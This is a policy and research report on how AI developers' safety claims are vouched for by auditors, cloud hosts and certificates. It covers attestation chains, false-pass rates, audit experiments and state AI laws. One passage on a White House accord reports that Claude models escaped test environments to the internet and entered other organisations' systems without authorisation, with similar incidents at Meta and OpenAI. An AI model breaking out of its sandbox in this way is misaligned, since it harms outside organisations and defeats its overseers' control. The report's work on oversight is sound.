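# Verifying AI developers' safety claims that rest on third-party attestation

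## Safety claims, attestations and the parties behind them

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) regularly make claims about the safety of their systems that outsiders cannot check. They report the computing power behind a model, where its training data came from and how they guard it, and what they did after an accident. Anyone who wants more than the developer's word usually relies on a third party, such as a cloud provider, an auditor, a testing contractor or a law firm. Investors have long relied on outsiders to vouch for company accounts. The practice is newer in AI, and the parties who vouch for a claim often got their information from another party.

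Any large AI developer will claim, in some form, that its model weights are stored securely. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A customer who asks for proof will probably get an audit firm's report rather than a chance to inspect the servers. This is often a SOC 2 report, a standard accountants' report on a service company's controls. The auditor tests some of those controls, such as how quickly departing staff lose access. On other points, the auditor accepts a *company representation*, a formal statement by the audited company that the auditor does not check.

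The developer's model weights are probably stored on machines owned by a cloud host. Auditors call the host a *subservice organisation*, meaning a supplier whose controls the audited company depends on. The developer's auditor can exclude the host's controls from testing (a *carve-out*). The customer must then turn to a second report, by the host's own auditor, with its own representations and perhaps its own carve-outs. If the host also promises that the weights stay encrypted in memory while the processor works on them, that promise depends on the chip maker, whose processors can sign a report of the software they are running (*remote attestation*). The host's auditor cannot look inside the chip, so it relies on the manufacturer's account of what the chip does.

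The customer is now trusting the developer, its auditor, the host, the host's auditor and the chip maker. Even if all five are honest and competent, the claim could still be false if an engineer has copied the weights to a research cluster that neither audit covered. The two audits are also not independent checks if both assume that the processor works as advertised, because a single flaw in the chip would undermine both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

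### Authentic, true and relevant

In this report, a *safety claim* is a developer's checkable statement about its systems or practices, such as "This test environment has no internet access." "We take security seriously" does not qualify, because no observation could count against it. *Evidence* is anything that would probably look different if the claim were false, such as access logs, network settings, invoices or the machine itself. An *attestation* is a party's statement, or a device's signed message, that something is true, offered for others to rely on. *Verification* means comparing the claim with the evidence, and it is most valuable when the person doing it does not depend on the claimant's account of that evidence. The *relying party* is anyone who acts on an attestation, such as a regulator, customer, insurer, investor or member of the public. In an *attestation chain*, each party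 relies on the one before instead of checking the fact itself. The same firm can therefore both rely on an attestation and make one, as when the developer's auditor relies on the host's auditor and attests to the customer.

Someone holding an attestation needs to ask separately whether it is authentic, whether it is true and whether it bears on safety, because it can pass one of these tests and fail another. An audit report is authentic if the firm named on the cover issued it and nobody has altered it since. Digital signatures can settle that almost completely, provided the signing key is safe. A signed report can still be false if the auditor made a mistake or believed a false representation, or if the developer changed its settings after the auditor left.

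A genuine and accurate report may have little to do with safety. For example, it may cover the systems behind a chat product when the unreleased weights are stored elsewhere, or cover the weights thoroughly when the main danger comes from what the model does for paying customers. Technical methods for producing attestations have made the most progress on authenticity, but that progress doesn't justify confidence that a report is accurate or relevant to safety.

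### Four families of claim

Most of the safety claims for which developers rely on third parties concern computing power, the provenance of data, security or the handling of incidents. Computing power matters because lawmakers use it to decide whom to regulate. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California, New York and Illinois all define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York and Illinois expressly count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A developer's count of its own operations can therefore determine whether it has any duties under these laws.

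| Family | Example of a claim | Who holds the original evidence | Who usually vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | "Training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations" | Developer (job logs); cloud provider (usage and billing records) | Cloud provider |
| Data provenance | "We had a licence for this material" | Developer (datasets, filters); data suppliers (contracts, collection records) | Data contractor |
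| Security | "The weights are stored securely"; "this test environment has no internet access" | Developer, cloud host and testing contractor (settings, access logs) | Certificate auditor, cloud provider or testing contractor |
| Incident handling | "We contained the breach and no customer data left" | Developer and affected companies (system logs, internal messages) | Forensic firm or law firm |

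The developer is a paying client or customer of nearly everyone in the last column, which gives them a reason to keep it happy but does not make their statements false. They also differ in how much they can see. A cloud provider keeps billing records whether or not anyone makes a safety claim, so the records are hard to tailor to one. They show that machines were busy, but much less about what the machines were doing. A law firm investigating an incident may see nearly everything, but much of what it learns may fall under *legal privilege*, the rule that lets a client withhold communications with its lawyers, and some work done for them, from disclosure.

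### Why developers do not simply publish the evidence

Publishing the evidence would reduce the number of parties readers have to trust. This would work for some claims, but most face obstacles. Detailed training logs would show competitors how a developer built its model and what it spent. A full description of the defences around the weights would help the people those defences are meant to stop. Training data and incident logs can contain personal information, including users' conversations, that the developer has no right to release.

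AI developers also face legal risk. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class-action suit against OpenAI over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs say the breach violated a computer-fraud statute. Duball also cites the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, which warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company facing such claims will expect a frank account of an incident to be used as evidence in court.

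Legislators have largely accepted these reasons. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, California lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows redactions on the same grounds. A New York developer that removes a passage must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the full text for five years. This rule is sensible, but readers must also trust that a passage withheld as a trade secret was one, and not just embarrassing to the developer.

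In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude from this that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the leading developers. Much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential, and lay readers could not interpret it. Companies' publications rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. The paper proposes that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish conclusions, stating their confidence on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI developers or insure AI risks, and so stand to gain if the proposal is adopted. The argument does not depend on their disinterest, because anyone who accepts that some evidence must stay secret, but does not want to take the developer's word for it, needs someone else to examine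 it.

### The White House accord

Brundage and colleagues list users, insurers, investors and policymakers among those who need such checks. In the autumn of 2026 the US government joined them, in its own fashion. On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The two-page document, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it, describes four layers of oversight:

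- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls as well;
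- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The clause about hacking followed recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed test incidents of their own. It had turned out that a developer could claim a test environment had no internet access without knowing that the claim was false.

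The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they agreed that each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI, which was on the list in September.

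All of this remains voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditors are also due to start a month before the minimum standards are due, so unless they bring their own criteria, they will at first measure companies against rules that the companies are still writing.

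### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act imposes the duties, and developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with the laws of California and New York as rules under which developers assess their own risks and disclose the results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's reports, which developers post on their websites, with similar European disclosures that go directly to regulators. A customer or insurer in Europe therefore depends on an official having read the material critically, while one in California can read it directly, except for the redacted parts.

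California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how they use third parties to assess that risk. With each new model they must also report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, "if any", as Davis Wright Tremaine puts it, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

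The legislature considered requiring yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, an analysis of an earlier draft. That date would have given an industry of AI auditors time to develop, but the enacted law does not require the audits. According to another Assembly analysis, late changes also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public reports. The state's emergency office now receives confidential summaries of them.

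Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the general design, in which the state trusts companies to devise and disclose their practices, because they hold most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to verify. They also grant that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". That seems an understatement, since much of the evidence the state can use for verification is summaries that the companies wrote.

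New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments brought the act into line with California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. Here too, the final act omits an audit requirement that was in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

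Under the New York act, a large developer must publish a detailed account of how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. It breaks the law if it does not follow that account, but no outsider has to confirm that it does. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that relies on its cloud host's certificate to claim that its weights are securely stored, with no cause to doubt the certificate, would probably qualify for the exemption, so the ban gives it little reason to check what the certificate is based on.

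Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred or of having good reason to believe so. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury or meets another of the act's tests, such as harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The state may therefore never learn of an unpublicised theft that has not yet hurt anyone. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, and the public will get anonymised totals once a year from 2028.

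Illinois is so far the only US state to require an outside audit. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Under the conditions Latham & Watkins describes, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

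The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. A company that promised little in its framework will find that part of the audit easier to pass. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The copies it must send to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency are also redacted.

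Other legislatures are considering a different arrangement, in which the government would license the auditors. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", that would require large developers to retain federally licensed "independent verification organizations". Virginia has ordered its officials to study whether such a scheme would work.

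## Models and field experiments on the worth of an attestation

A relying party can treat an attestation like any other evidence and ask how much more likely it would be to exist if the claim were true than if it were false. The party can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how strongly to believe the claim.

Suppose a customer wants to know whether a security control works, such as the one that ends departing staff's access to model weights. Before seeing any certificate, she puts the probability at 0.90. A working control gets a certificate with probability 0.95, since auditors sometimes fail a good control over missing paperwork. A broken control gets one with probability 0.10. Once she sees the certificate, her belief should be:

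P(works, given the certificate) = (0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.855 ÷ 0.865 ≈ 0.99

Her doubt has fallen from one chance in ten to about one in 87. If the auditor instead certifies 90% of broken controls, the same calculation gives 0.855 ÷ 0.945, or about 0.905, and she has learned almost nothing. (The allegations against Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security certificates, concern something like this.) Both auditors are equally good at recognising controls that work, so they differ only in their false-pass rate, which an audit report does not normally include. She can't easily infer that rate from the number of clients who pass. With these figures the strict auditor passes about 87% of controls and the lax one about 95%, a gap that slightly better clients could explain.

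### Longer chains

In the earlier example of stored weights, the customer had to trust four parties besides the developer. If each party is reliable with probability 0.95 and they fail independently, all four are reliable with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. With ten parties, the probability falls to about 0.60.

An unsound link can mean that the certificate would have appeared whether or not the claim is true, though it does not make the claim false. If the strict auditor's certificate depends on such a four-link chain, a broken control gets one with probability 0.81 × 0.10 + 0.19 × 1, or about 0.27. The customer's belief that the control works is then 0.97 instead of 0.99, which means the chance that it is broken has risen from one in 87 to one in 33.

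Multiplying the probabilities overstates the chance that at least one link fails if the links tend to fail together. If four links always failed together, all four would be sound with probability 0.95, the same as for a single link. Shared weaknesses do more harm when a relying party counts on one check to catch what another missed.

### When two auditors share a blind spot

Two auditors who each miss a fault with probability 0.2 will both miss it with probability 0.04 if their misses are independent. If the misses are correlated, the probability is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each auditor's miss rate and ρ (rho) is the correlation, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for auditors who miss exactly the same faults. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss the fault with probability 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The second auditor then catches 40% of the faults the first one misses, compared with 80% if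 their misses were independent.

Some of this correlation is common-cause failure, as when both auditors read the same altered log. But checks can also fail together without sharing anything. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained that this happens because some inputs are hard for everyone.

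Reliability engineers measure the problem with a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, an industrial safety standard gives an expected range of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronics of deliberately varied design. In one study, nine language models from seven model families, acting as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander translate this into a beta factor of about 0.46, far above that range, but caution that the judges were scoring text, not conducting audits.

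The overlap between two auditors does not determine how much a larger panel would help. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, showed that two different models fit the same pairwise figures. Nine reviewers together miss 4.6% of faults in a model where some faults are invisible to everybody, but only 0.9% in one where faults vary smoothly in difficulty. Distinguishing the models would require data on panels of three or more.

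### A protocol for grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a protocol that grades an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three axes, whereas professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. They designed it for audits of AI agents (systems that use tools and act with little supervision) and for audits in which an AI agent does the checking. They use "substrate" to mean the technology that a system depends on, including its model, tools and hosting.

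| Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same reporting line | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | An outside party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
| Substrate: what technology do auditor and audited system share? | Same model, tools and hosting | Different model version, but shared tools or hosting | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data |
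| Evidence: who could have altered it unnoticed? | The agent's own account | Logs that the provider controls | Signed records in a log that outsiders witness | Records from protected hardware that attests to its software |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. The argument for this rule is that a company seeking an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. A captured auditor will sign anything, an auditor that runs the same model will tend to miss what the audited system missed, and altered records can support any conclusion. An audit therefore gets a 0 if the auditor uses the developer's model to read the agent's account of itself, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If a company will not disclose what technology it uses, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1.

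A high grade does not make the evidence relevant. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a digital fingerprint made from a web page after a download limit had cut the page short. Anyone can confirm that the fingerprint is genuine, but it covers only part of the page. They therefore want every important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

They also calculate what share of four kinds of fault different audits would find in an agent that checks invoices. An internal team that uses a second agent of the same model family and reads the provider's logs finds and reports 5.9% of two kinds of fault and none of the other two. An outside firm with different technology and attested records finds at least 77.3% of every kind. An internal team with that technology and those records (51.6% at worst) far outperforms an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family (8.9%).

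These results follow from inputs the authors chose. They assume, for instance, that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches and that a paid outside firm reports 90%. They warn that the study "validates the model, not the world", and that the 5.9% could be from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible inputs. The model also leaves out false alarms and any faults that human auditors find for themselves.

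Even within the model, the minimum of the three grades is a crude summary. Audits with a minimum of 1 find between 0% and 51.6% of the faults they are worst at finding, so the protocol requires auditors to publish all three grades. An average would be worse, because it overstates the assurance in 92% of possible combinations of grades, compared with 27% for the minimum.

### The Gujarat experiment

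The best field evidence on false passes comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they hire and pay the auditor themselves. The regulator certified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost an estimated 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors therefore seem to have reported measurements they did not take.

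Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of these for the reform, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
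- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

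The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-checked some of these plants without warning their auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
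| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit in the final survey | 57% | 60% (difference not statistically significant) |
| Average pollution in the final survey | – | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Under the old system, auditors often reported plants as just inside the limit, where a reading would attract little attention. They reported 7% of particulate readings as over the limit, while the re-checks put 59% over. They must have passed at least 88% of the readings that should have failed, so the lax auditor in the Bayesian example, who passes 90%, is realistic.

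Across all pollutants, Duflo and colleagues' figures imply that auditors under the old system passed at least 65% of the readings that were over the limit. A passing report raised the probability that a reading was actually within the limit from 56% to at most 66%. Under the reform, auditors passed about 14% of over-limit readings, and a passing report raised the probability from about 62% to as much as 92%. Day-to-day variation in pollution explains some of the disagreement between audits and re-checks, but it would not bunch the auditors' readings just below the limit.

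Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the reform, so better auditors do not explain the change. It is harder to tell which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced it as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but every auditor in the reformed group got them at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without re-checks, auditors could collect the higher fee without reporting more accurately, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

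Honest reporting reduced pollution, but nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. Moderate polluters may have responded less because they had little to fear from an accurate report. According to its own records, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants less than 1.5 times over. About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, under either system.

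The researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They also note that two years is a short time, and that the re-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

Ghanem and Al-Bander would give the old-system auditors a 2 for principal independence, because they were separate firms that the plants paid. In their model, such a firm reports 90% of the faults it catches. Gujarat's auditors reported at most 35% of the violations at the plants they audited. The comparison is inexact because some auditors probably never took the measurement and so caught nothing, but it is a reason to distrust the model's finding that changing the technology is worth more than changing who pays the auditor.

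### Auditors in factories

Who pays the auditor seems to matter less in factory inspections. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers met buyers' rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They found 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before.

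The team's make-up mattered about as much. Better-trained auditors reported more violations, as did more experienced ones up to a point, and all-male teams reported fewer than all-female or mixed teams. Teams reported slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the difference could have been chance.

Unlike the Gujarat researchers, Short and colleagues did not assign auditors at random, and nobody went back to count the real violations. Comparing audits of the same factory over time removes some of the possible bias, but the results show only that some audits report more violations than others. Even the audits that reported the most may have missed many. Short and colleagues cite a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibited.

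Payment may have had a modest effect partly because the supplier often controlled little else. Buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that pays for the audit but cannot switch auditors has less influence over the auditor than a plant in Gujarat had.

### Financial auditors and their inspector

Companies listed on US stock exchanges also choose and pay their auditors, but since 2002 the auditors have had their own inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Every year it reviews a selection of each large firm's audits. The most serious of the common findings, known as a Part I.A finding, is that a firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. As the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte, such a finding does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong.

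*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the rate of such findings at the four largest firms was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The 2025 rates ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG. Among smaller firms, BDO's rate was 34%, down from 86% in 2023, and Grant Thornton's was 33%. Inspectors choose most of these audits because the audits look risky, so the rates probably overstate how common such faults are.

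EY credits its improvement to $1 billion of investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% for 2025, and the probability of so large a drop by chance alone is about 1 in 14,000. Audit firms can contest draft findings in private, so outsiders cannot see whether the board removed any.

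The PCAOB still found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). That result does not suggest a general collapse in inspection standards, but it doesn't address the suspicion of favours to the largest firms. An inspector's report is itself an attestation, and the public does not know its false-pass rate.

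In Britain, inspectors judged that 79% of 116 audits needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026). The *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator, reports that only about half of audits at firms outside the largest reached that standard. Smaller firms are probably the better guide to AI, because AI auditing is new and its auditors have had little time to develop their methods.

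### Who should pay the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Letting the developer pay the auditor is simple and needs no public body with the skill to match auditors to companies. It also avoids frequent reassignment, which would waste the time an auditor spends learning a client's systems. Duflo and colleagues accept this last point about financial audits and suggest assignments of more than one year. They add that an auditor in a market with few firms has more reputation to lose, but they doubt that this is enough, since US financial audits and credit ratings have failed badly in very concentrated markets.

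Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result would have changed little in Gujarat, where a plant that disliked an honest report could hire another auditor the next year. Licensing auditors is not enough by itself either, since Gujarat's auditors all had licences that the regulator could withdraw. Some evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, limit the money they take from developers, but a developer can decline to work with them.

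The evidence favours having someone other than the developer choose the auditor, even if the developer still pays. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could use it to appoint auditors for several years at a time. No auditor would then lose a client by reporting a fault.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms, whereas only six companies signed the White House accord. With so few clients, an auditor may depend on one developer for much of its income. There are also few auditors, so assigning them at random achieves little, and a regulator will hesitate to disqualify one that nobody can replace. The auditors are likely to share methods, and perhaps the AI models they use as tools, so a second opinion may add less than it seems to.

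Small numbers also make it hard to measure auditors' performance. If an inspector repeated six AI audits and found nothing wrong, the true rate of faulty audits could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. An inspector would learn more by rechecking a random sample of each audit's individual findings, such as "these former employees have no access".

Re-checking works only for findings that a second person can test in the same way. In the Gujarat experiment, re-checkers measured the same pollutants, at the same points in the plant, with the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. An inspector could similarly test whether an AI developer's test environment has no route to the internet. There is no comparable procedure for judging whether a developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk is adequate, and two competent auditors could honestly disagree about it.

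Timing is a problem even for simple facts. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks, and the typical re-check in Gujarat came ten days after the audit. If a second AI auditor disagrees with the first after a similar delay, the reason may be that the system has changed. The developer would need to preserve the system's settings and logs from the day of the audit in a form that the developer could not later alter.

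Where repeating a measurement is impractical, an inspector could plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman for this kind of test. Ghanem and Al-Bander want researchers to insert known faults into test agents to measure how often different auditors miss the same ones. For example, an AI developer could let an inspector leave a former employee's account open or remove entries from a log. This would give the false-pass rate needed for the Bayesian calculation, at least for the kinds of fault the inspector thought to plant.

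## Security certificates and the suppliers they cover

A certified public accountant (CPA) writes the SOC 2 report that an AI developer shows its customers, under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, objects to the phrase in an interview in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, because accountants may have examined different things at two companies that display the same badge.

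### How a SOC 2 report is made

The AICPA sets criteria under five headings: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and accurately). The company's management chooses which headings the report will cover. Management then describes the company's system, lists the controls it relies on to meet the criteria, and signs an *assertion* that the description is fair and the controls suitable. The CPA gives an opinion on the same points and, as the Journal of Accountancy explains, describes the tests and their results. The company therefore writes much of the report, including the list of controls to test.

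In a Type 1 report, the auditor considers only whether the controls are well designed on a given date, while in a Type 2 report the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period. OneTrust, which sells privacy software, has published a Type 2 report for the year to 30 September 2025. The auditor gave an opinion on whether OneTrust's controls gave "reasonable assurance" that it met its "service commitments and system requirements". Because the auditor judges a company partly against what it promised its customers, a company that never promised to keep out a foreign intelligence service can get a clean opinion even if it couldn't keep one out.

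Auditors usually test a sample, so they can miss failures. If a company fails to close the accounts of 5% of departing staff on time, a random sample of 25 departures has about a 28% chance of containing none of the failures (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). Sometimes there is nothing to sample. For example, an auditor cannot test how a company responded to security incidents if it had none. The auditor should then state in the report that the control could not be tested.

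Developers also advertise certificates from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which work differently.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over a particular service | How a company manages information-security risk | How a company manages the AI systems it builds or uses |
| Issuer | CPA firm | Certification body, usually an accredited one | Certification body, usually an accredited one |
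| What the customer sees | A long, usually confidential report with tests and results | A short certificate stating its scope | A short certificate stating its scope |
| Period | A stretch of time in the past | Usually three years, with yearly check-ups | Usually three years, with yearly check-ups |

An ISO 27001 auditor checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to match and corrects its mistakes. An ISO 42001 auditor does much the same for AI. Anthropic lists its ISO 42001 certificate among those that provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That is fair if it means an outsider confirmed that Anthropic has a process for managing risk. ISO 42001 does not set a level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, so a certificate is no evidence that Anthropic has chosen the right level.

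### How a control falls between two reports

According to an AICPA comparison on the US Department of Labor's website (2022), management also chooses how a SOC 2 report treats suppliers such as a cloud host. Under the inclusive method, the auditor tests the supplier's controls too. The supplier's management must then sign its own assertion and representation letter, according to Schneider Downs' *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports*. A large cloud host has little reason to do this for each of its customers, which probably helps explain why carve-outs, which exclude the supplier's controls, are common.

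A report with a carve-out lists the controls that the company expects its supplier to have. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* calls this list "a disclosure requirement, not a tested assertion". The report also lists duties for the company's customers, such as closing their former employees' accounts. The cloud host's report has a similar list of duties for its customers, including the AI developer.

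Suppose a developer keeps its model weights in rented storage that can log every download. The host's auditor confirms that the logging works once a customer switches it on, and the host's report lists switching it on as the customer's responsibility. But the developer's report excludes the host from testing and lists "logging of access to stored data" as the host's responsibility. Both auditors have done what they agreed to do, but neither has checked whether the logging is on. If it is off, an engineer could copy the weights without leaving a record.

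A customer with both reports could find this gap by comparing the duties in the host's report with the controls in the developer's, but getting both may be difficult. For example, Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page offers Microsoft's report on its Azure OpenAI service only to readers who accept Microsoft's confidentiality terms. Under SOC 2's criterion on managing suppliers, CC 9.2, an auditor would normally check whether the developer reviews its host's report. That review helps only if the reviewer notices the duty that nobody has taken on.

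### What OpenAI and Anthropic have had examined

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of eight business products its SOC 2 Type 2 report and two ISO certificates cover. All three cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex and the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and includes every SOC 2 category except processing integrity. Only users with an account can read the report, and the portal's public page does not name the auditor.

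OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page also lists an ISO 42001 management system covering its "AI products and models". It says the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" OpenAI's business products. The registry's entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), classes the evaluation as a self-assessment, and so does the badge on OpenAI's page. A customer who read only the page's text could mistake OpenAI's own questionnaire answers for a third party's findings.

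Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for its commercial products, and provides copies on request. According to Anthropic's announcement, the ISO 42001 certificate was issued by Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits. Other certificates draw on these. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), a state approval for Claude, describes the product as part of an environment that Anthropic's SOC 2 auditor has assessed. A Texas agency that treats this certification and the SOC 2 report as independent may be counting some of the same evidence twice.

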